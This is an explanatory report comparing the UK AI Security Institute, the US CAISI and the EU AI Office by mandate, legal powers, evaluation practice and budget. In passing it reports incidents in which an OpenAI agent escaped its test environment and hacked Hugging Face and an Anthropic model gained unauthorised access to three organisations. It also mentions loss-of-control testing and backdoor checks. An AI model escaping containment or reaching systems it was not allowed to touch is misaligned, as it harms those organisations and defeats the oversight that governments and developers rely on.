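# Government AI safety bodies: their mandates compared with their staff, budgets and expertise

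## What government AI safety bodies are and where they came from

Government AI safety bodies are public organisations that test the most capable AI models, help write standards for them or enforce rules on the companies that build them. The three best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a longer name in autumn 2026, and the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. All three date from 2023 or 2024. AISI and CAISI depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, while the AI Office enforces a law.

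### Frontier models and the companies behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, program, answer chemistry questions and operate other software, whereas older AI systems did a single job. No fixed score defines the category, and a model that led the field in 2023 would not qualify today. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that the term was contested and used it to mean "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". The institute's remit also included some narrow systems that could do enough harm. EU law uses a different term, general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

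A handful of mostly American companies build these models. The executives who met President Trump in September 2026 included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai compete with them, often with open-weight models, for which the developer publishes the numbers learned in training so that anyone can download and run the model. The British and EU bodies therefore mostly examine the products of foreign companies, and the US center has the same problem with Chinese models.

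### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. Unlike a car's roadworthiness test, an evaluation has no pass or fail result. The British founding paper ruled out both a pass mark and any power to set conditions for release.

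Most American developers keep their best models on their own computers, so outside testers need their consent. The British government obtained a pledge of "priority access" from the leading companies before it founded its institute, and CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers. Consent matters most for pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's consent, but nobody can recall the copies if testing finds a problem. CAISI needed no permission to download DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it evaluated in April 2026, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the center.

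Next comes the choice of risks, since no team can test for everything. The British paper picked four areas in 2023:

- capabilities that would help a malicious user, for instance with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination;
- the strength of safeguards against people who try to break them;
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

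CAISI has a narrower remit, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The weapons work is also the best argument for government involvement. The British department pointed out that such tests need very sensitive knowledge, which companies and universities do not hold.

The evaluators then turn each risk into tasks with results they can check. To find out whether a model could help a hacker, for example, a team might build a mock company network, plant a weakness in it, tell the model to break in and record how far it gets. For chemistry, specialists might write the questions and mark the answers. AISI publishes much of the software it uses for this work, including a toolkit called Inspect, so that outside researchers can build on it.

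Testers repeat each task because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. They also have to give the model the tools that a real user would, such as a web browser or a command line. To test safeguards, people or automated programs attack the finished system to see whether the safeguards hold.

Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the results. A model that fails at the mock network may be unable to hack, or the testers may have given it poor instructions. The British paper called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and put it on the institute's research list. Successes can also mislead. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself) asked to book a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking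 exists would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Kapoor recommends reading the whole sequence of steps, but this is slow and there is still no standard procedure for it.

The last step is a report to the developer, the rest of government and sometimes the public. Reports from AISI and CAISI are advisory. The British founding paper said explicitly that the institute would not call any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

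### The taskforce and its successors

The British body came first, created out of alarm at the release of ChatGPT, which Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding paper. In April 2023 the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, as the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists it, which later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Besides safety research, its job was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the UK's own AI industry.

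On 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the UK government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute took over the taskforce's safety research, and the technology department kept the taskforce's other two jobs. Ministers justified the institute on the grounds that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Its first assignment was to have tests ready before the following year's models were released. In a review of its first year, the institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such an organisation.

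The United States created its own AI Safety Institute the same year, under President Biden. The British announcement of 2 November already named it as a partner, and Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, promised that the two would work "in lockstep". The administration placed the US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has no tradition of policing companies.

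Unlike Britain and the United States, which founded their institutes without an AI statute, the European Union passed a law, the AI Act, and in 2024 the European Commission set up the AI Office to implement it. According to the British paper, the institute's findings were expected to inform later regulation.

### New names

The British institute has changed its name once and the American one twice. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. At the same time, the UK government announced a criminal misuse team in partnership with the Home Office (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security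 implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His letter contradicts the OECD's entry, which dates the change to January.

According to Computer Weekly, Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Most of it has stayed the same. The AI Security Institute still tests for cyber misuse and weak safeguards, and still studies whether models could escape human control and how AI might influence people. But the research areas it gives as examples no longer include bias and discrimination, which were among the priorities in the 2023 paper.

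The American change was sharper in tone. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The date is inferred from a notice published the next day by an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", an odd charge against an institute that worked through voluntary agreements. Lutnick kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told the center to look for backdoors (hidden ways of making a system misbehave) in adversaries' models and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Representative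 Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to write the center into law, said at a later hearing that it had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"; the text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. A week earlier he had argued that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order keeps the existing legal definition, which Mondaq summarises in *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond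 human ability.

By 12 October, Reuters was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in a report that CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Trump's order almost certainly explains the new name, though officials do not seem to have announced the change or given a separate reason. Little else has changed on paper. The task list that NIST publishes under *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is Lutnick's list of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits about which parts of NIST help. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is still more familiar.

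The AI Office has kept its name and still uses the word "safety" for its unit A3, which deals with the most capable models.

### An institute, a standards center and a regulator

AISI is a research and testing institute within the UK government. It describes itself as a "research organisation", and its founding paper said it was "not a regulator". It produces knowledge for ministers, allied governments and the developers whose models it tests. The institute places itself in the technology department, but the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page assigns it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

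CAISI tests models, as AISI does, but it also helps companies write voluntary standards and is their main point of contact in the US government. American officials disagree about whether the standards or the testing matters more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress that the center should concentrate on standards because that is "what NIST is really good at". At the same hearing, Obernolte valued the evaluations, which he sees as tools for the agencies that already regulate particular sectors.

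The AI Office is a regulator. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists its powers under the AI Act, which include evaluating general-purpose models, demanding information and corrective measures from their providers, and imposing sanctions. The office also promotes AI more than the other two bodies do, with units for robotics, health and innovation policy, so safety is one part of its work.

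If a company refuses a request, AISI and CAISI have no legal recourse, but the AI Office can order the company to comply and back the order with a penalty. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. It adds that AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, although it appears to have more influence over the rest of its government.

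### What oversight means

Overseeing a frontier model requires knowing what it can do, judging whether that is acceptable, and being able to have it changed or stopped. Evaluations show what the model can do, but someone with the authority to judge must decide how much danger is too much, because test results can't settle that. Having the model changed or stopped requires legal power or enough leverage to make the company comply.

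A government can have all of these and still not have oversight if they are in separate offices that don't share information. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested at least one of them only days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

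The AI Office comes closest to formally holding all three. Whether a body can use its powers depends on its money, skilled staff, computing power, access to models and legal authority. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1943 that a foreign policy is solvent only when a country's commitments and its power balance. Similarly, a safety body's mandate is a commitment, and it needs these means to meet it.

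## What each body must do and what it can compel

Missions, legal duties and legal powers are easy to confuse because a press release can describe all of them as what a body "will do". A mission is a statement of purpose by an organisation or its minister, who can rewrite it at any time. A legal duty is a task the law requires the body to perform, so a parliament or court has grounds to object if the body neglects it. A legal power lets the body require something of others, usually with a penalty for refusing. A tax office, for instance, has a duty to collect the taxes the law imposes and the power to inspect a trader's accounts.

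AISI has a mission but no legal duties or powers. CAISI works from a task list that a cabinet secretary issued. The AI Office has duties and powers under EU law.

### AISI: influence without a statute

The 2023 founding paper gave the British institute the mission of minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. No Act of Parliament backs this mission, so a company that stopped cooperating would break no law. The institute has no legal duty to carry out the mission either. Parliament didn't have to vote when the government renamed the institute in 2025, and no law required the institute to keep bias and discrimination on its research list.

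AISI does have influence. According to Transformer, it feeds its work into regulatory regimes and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber defence. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This influence depends heavily on who holds office, because a prime minister with a different adviser could ignore the institute without repealing any law.

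AISI's lack of powers may help it gain access to models, since companies have less to fear from testers who can't fine them. By May 2026 it had already tested Mythos, the Anthropic model that set off that spring's debate about AI and hacking. The European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But this is only one case, and AISI also had a long head start, because the British government had obtained its pledge of priority access in 2023.

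### CAISI: six tasks from a cabinet secretary

The task list that Lutnick issued in June 2025, which NIST still publishes, has six items:

- write security guidelines with the rest of NIST and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
- compare American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign ones;
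- look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and tests;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and work for US dominance of international standards.

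These instructions bind only the center. It has to coordinate departments far larger than itself but cannot give them orders. The last task is awkward for a testing body because the EU's AI Act is an obvious candidate for "burdensome" regulation, and the EU's AI Office is an equally obvious partner for sharing test methods.

The center still gets a good deal done by agreement. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built under a joint research agreement with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, as saying that the government had picked chemistry as the subject and that it must "ultimately make the policy decisions". The agreement gives the center a test it can use, but no authority over the roughly 30 models that Scale tried it on.

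Congress has codified none of the six tasks, so the executive branch can change them, or how the center carries them out, without legislation. By the time CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had also renegotiated its older ones to match Lutnick's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Commerce Department then removed its web page about the new agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer reported. By November, two former officials were saying that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, fear that politicians could now alter or mute the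 center's findings. Others expect proximity to the president to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could easily be right.

The White House has also assigned some of the same subjects to a new group, the Super Intelligence Force. The group, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend policy on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the reporting of breaches by AI companies, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

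### What Congress might change

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has come closer than any other bill to giving the center a legal basis. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it in the U.S. Congress on 18 June, and the House Science Committee unanimously approved an amended version a week later. By early August the bill had gone no further.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the draft that went into that committee meeting, would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days from enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. It would require the center's director to do much of what CAISI does now: test American and adversary systems, offer voluntary agreements to companies outside adversary countries, and support voluntary standards. The director's new duties would be to check whether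 companies adopt the standards and to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the systems the law covers. The draft omits Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation and would instead let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries.

The draft would also raise the center's standing in Washington. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would also decide whether to publish evaluations, which appears to address the halt in publication, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director and the draft contains no protection against dismissal.

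Very little would change for companies. The draft expressly denies the director any "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority". The center couldn't publish what a company gives it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that material to regulate the company's related activities. The sponsors presumably want developers to share freely, which is a fair aim for a voluntary scheme. But a developer could show the center something alarming and know that no regulator could act on it. It is unclear whether the ban would cover results produced by the center's own staff, because these may not count as information that the company "provided".

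The new center would also be temporary, since the section lapses five years after enactment. The Secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST but would not have to. Special hiring rules would cover at most 15 technical experts. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte proposed lifting that cap but withdrew the amendment, conceding that the right number was not yet clear. He also withdrew an amendment that would have authorised more money.

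Obernolte's larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors of AI companies. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and Transformer judged that this left it almost no chance in the current Congress. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act of February 2026 would establish CAISI in law and require NIST to build tools for attacking and defending AI systems. A version cleared committee in 2024 but went no further, as MeriTalk noted when the senators reintroduced it.

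### The AI Office: requests, tests, orders and fines

The AI Act gives its enforcement powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. The final decision to fine a company therefore rests with the commissioners, who are politicians, rather than with the engineers who test the model. According to the Commission, the office's tasks include developing benchmarks, classifying models with systemic risk, drawing up codes of practice and investigating possible infringements. The office must also help national authorities apply the Act consistently.

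The Act also puts duties on companies for the office to enforce. Under Article 53, a provider (the EU's word for a company that puts a model on the market) must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 further requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if the weights are openly released. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

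These obligations began in August 2025, with a transition period for older models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then, most leading developers had signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that X had signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta had not signed at all. Both must still obey the law but can show compliance in other ways.

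Enforcement normally starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, and a panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

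If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself. Under the Act's 2024 wording, it may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. After consulting a board of member-state representatives, it can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. This power is the biggest legal difference between the office and AISI and CAISI.

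Under Article 93, the Commission may then require the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The orders apply only to the EU market.

A provider that ignores a request, refuses access or disregards an order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 7 percent ceiling often mentioned in press reports applies to other parts of the Act.

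All of these articles use the word "may". The Act requires the Commission to supervise providers but doesn't specify when it must open an investigation or test a particular model. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also faces pressure in the other direction. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

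### The first information requests

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Published accounts disagree about the day, but this report uses Monday 24 August 2026, the date in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had confirmed that the requests went out that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them the same day. The confusion probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies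 using new AI powers* (2026) quoted.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, including how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. The second set asked about copyright and training data. Euractiv and the Mondaq briefing report that more than 30 companies received this second set, whereas other reports give that figure for the requests as a whole. The number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is therefore unknown, and may be much smaller than 30.

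Mätzler says the letters bore the title "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request carries a fine for a false answer but none for silence, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel a reply. The same rules may not apply here. According to the Mondaq briefing, a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine for ignoring any request. Euractiv reports that companies must answer, but that the Commission sends a second request before it fines anyone for silence. If Euractiv is right, the office has started with the mildest form of its power, which would fit the "constructive dialogue" that a Commission official promised Soares.

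Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. A request does not in itself establish a breach. A few days later Euronews linked requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story on the blog Bot Mutiny, says the office wrote to the companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the questions matches the August safety letters, so these may well be the same requests.

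Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One possible reason is that the Act covers providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, while both incidents happened during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

### More work from the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act dated 8 July 2026, moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which was already preparing to enforce the rules on models. Here, a system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is a component of it.

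The office now supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. It also supervises systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, but French authorities would generally still supervise a French start-up's legal assistant running on the same model. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), described this as a way to centralise oversight, and it spares a company like OpenAI from dealing with 27 national supervisors over one product.

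In one respect, the office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. The Mondaq briefing describes inspections of a provider's premises and interviews with people under investigation, neither of which appears in Articles 91 to 93, which cover models. An inspector could visit a company about its chatbot but would have to request access to the model behind it. Much of the new workload will arrive later, because the same package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

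### Mythos and Fable: the power and the expertise in different offices

The US government has shown that it can stop a frontier model without any AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls and decides what American companies may supply to foreigners. In 2025 the department named the bureau as one of the offices with which CAISI would regularly "collaborate and coordinate".

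CAISI seems to have had little influence on the dispute with Anthropic. Transformer, drawing on Politico, names the officials who weighed in at the start: Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the export bureau's head Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides. Nobody from CAISI is on the list, but its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but by then the argument was largely about terms. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, and another official pushed for demands friendlier to industry. CAISI played a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

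The motive for the restrictions is uncertain. Transformer treats them as a reaction to Mythos, while Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, citing the news agency UPI, describes temporary restrictions that followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Both explanations could be true, but if the dispute was the main cause, even an influential CAISI would have had little to contribute, because its tests could not have settled it. Export controls are also a clumsy safety tool because they govern who may receive a product and set no safety standard for a developer to meet, so Anthropic had to bargain its way back.

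H.R. 9363 would have changed this episode only in part. The center's director would have had a right to take part in any formal White House process on AI policy, but an informal dispute among advisers may not count as one. The bill's ban on using companies' information to regulate them might also have prevented the export bureau from relying on material that Anthropic had given the center. In the EU, a single office could now demand access to Mythos, test it and prepare an order restricting it, though the order would apply only to the European market.

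### Duty, power and addressee

| Body | Source of its tasks | What it can compel | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mission set by ministers | Nothing | Nobody; developers cooperate by choice |
| CAISI today | Six tasks set by the Commerce Secretary | Nothing | Nobody; developers cooperate by choice |
| CAISI's successor under H.R. 9363 (draft of June 2026) | Legal duties that lapse after five years | Nothing from companies; a place in White House processes on AI policy | The White House |
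| AI Office, for models | AI Act | Information, access for testing, corrective measures and withdrawal from the EU market, with fines | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters |
| AI Office, for some AI systems | AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Information, interviews and inspections of premises | Providers that built the underlying model themselves; very large platforms and search engines |
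| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Export law | Limits on supplying a model to foreigners | American developers |

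## Budgets and what they count

AISI's planned budget is £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year. Many newspapers print one of these numbers without its period, which can badly mislead readers. Reports also mix money a government has promised with money a body has received.

### Promises, budgets and permissions

A multi-year total is the sum a government promises to cover several years. Ministers like to announce these totals because they are large, and don't always say how long the money has to last. An annual budget is what a body plans to spend in one financial year. Only its accounts, published later, show what it actually spent.

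In the United States, Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It authorises spending up to a certain sum, then appropriates the money in a separate law. An authorisation alone provides no money. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised, and sometimes nothing. CAISI may therefore receive none of the $20 million that a bill "provides" for it.

Budget years also differ. Britain's runs from April to March. The American one runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The EU budgets by calendar year.

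### AISI: a freeze, then £120 million more

AISI began with £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. This was a launch sum, so comparing it with a later annual budget won't show whether the institute has grown or shrunk.

The £240 million came from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead. It was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Four months later, the technology department published its planned yearly budgets for AISI, which were £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million covers only those last four years, so although it is much larger than the original £100 million, it gives AISI slightly less per year than the 2025/26 budget.

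The Spending Review cut AISI's budget by 9 percent in cash terms, then froze it until 2030. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. According to a footnote to the department's table, the money is meant "to maintain current operations".

Other bodies in the same table get more money. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research projects, rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets £131 million in 2026/27, more than twice AISI's budget. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion the department plans to spend on research and development over the four years. In 2025, then, ministers wanted to keep AISI going but had no plan to expand it. The department warns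 that its figures are only a guide, since it may move money between years and programmes.

The press often reports the two British figures together. In September 2026, Mint described AISI as the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, citing the £240 million and "an annual budget of about £66 million". Both numbers are real, but the £66 million was for the year that had ended in March, and the plan for the current year was £60 million.

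A month later, HM Treasury promised AISI "an additional £120 million" for testing new systems, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). John Healey, the Chancellor, confirmed the funding in his first Budget on 28 October. The sum is half the total the department had planned to give AISI up to 2030. Hürriyet Daily News linked the wider package to the security incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had put governments under pressure to act.

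The Treasury did not give a period for the £120 million, although in the same announcement it gave the AI Economics Institute, a new research body, £23 million "over the next three years". The Spending Review period also has three years left after the current year. If AISI's money follows the same schedule, it adds £40 million a year from April 2027, raising the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over four years, including the current one, it would raise the annual budget to £90 million. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would be £180 million that year and then return to £60 million.

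For AISI, whether the money comes every year or only once matters almost as much as the amount. A researcher on a permanent contract needs a salary every year, so £40 million a year could pay for a much larger team than a single payment of that size, which would be better suited to computers and outside contracts.

The money seems to be new. *Budget Bytes*, an analysis by the British technology trade association techUK, describes the AI security and cyber funding as "new money" but complains that the Budget "repackages existing money for quantum". techUK had lobbied for a bigger AISI budget and was pleased with the result, but since it noticed recycled money in quantum, it would probably have noticed it in AI security too. Nobody outside government can yet tell whether the technology department will have to cut other programmes to find some of the £120 million. If it does, the money would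 still be new to AISI.

The same Budget funded other work that newspapers may describe as AI safety. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, including support for British technology firms. techUK counts at least £415 million for AI security, of which AISI gets less than 30 percent. A biosecurity programme gets £165 million, more than AISI, and its new laboratory will also receive model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another £70 million will create a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* places it in the National Cyber Security Centre.

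The item closest to AISI's work is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit. According to Koopman, it will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This overlaps with AISI's research on loss of control, so the two will need to work closely together. A total of British spending on the risks of advanced AI should include both budgets, but a comparison of testing bodies should leave out the unit's, because investigating a live incident is a different job from testing a model in advance.

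### CAISI: $10 million, a loan and a permission

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The sum didn't change when Lutnick rewrote the center's instructions in 2025.

The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer spreads the loan over two years and adds half of it to the appropriation, for a total of about $15 million this year. Agencies normally have to repay at least part of what they borrow from the fund. The loan therefore lets CAISI do more now but may leave it with less to spend later, and it provides no money after the two years.

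Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. On 8 November ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year, without giving a separate appropriation for the new year. When Congress starts a year without a full budget, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the old rate, so $10 million is the most likely figure for now. If the second half of the loan falls in fiscal 2027, the center would have about $15 million again that year, then $10 million the next year unless Congress acts.

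Support for an increase is broad. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He didn't name a sum. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted more money for the center, as did OpenAI, whose models it tests. It is unusual for a company to ask for a better-funded examiner, though it may have good reasons to want a competent one, including the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

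H.R. 9363, the bill that would give the center a legal basis, would authorise $20 million a year. If Congress appropriated the full amount, the center would get twice its present appropriation, but only a third more than the $15 million it has this year with the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with this money the center could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

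Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. The Great American AI Act, his larger draft with Trahan, would authorise $100 million. At $1.34 to the pound, $100 million is about £75 million, more than AISI's planned £60 million but less than AISI would have if the new £120 million lasted three years. Obernolte's figure would give CAISI a budget similar to AISI's but well below the industry's spending. H.R. 9363's $20 million a year also adds up to $100 million, but over the five years before its provisions on the center lapse.

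Accounts differ on why the committee left the figure at $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Lofgren said she would have voted for the amendment. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that a House rule stopped amendments for more money before anyone formally introduced them. The rule prevents a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which for the center is currently $20 million, the same amount as in the bill.

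Both accounts may be partly true. Members of Congress sometimes offer an amendment that they know will fail, speak in its favour and withdraw it. If that happened here, the ceiling was the real obstacle, and Obernolte's uncertainty was a polite reason to stop. A costed plan from the center could help its case if uncertainty was the problem, but if the ceiling was the problem, the appropriators would have to raise it, however good the plan.

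### The AI Office: one figure without a period

The only reported sum for the AI Office is €46.5 million, or about $55 million. Transformer took the figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, for an autumn 2025 article on the office's hiring problems, and compared it with AISI's initial £100 million. The article doesn't specify how many years the money covers or what it pays for.

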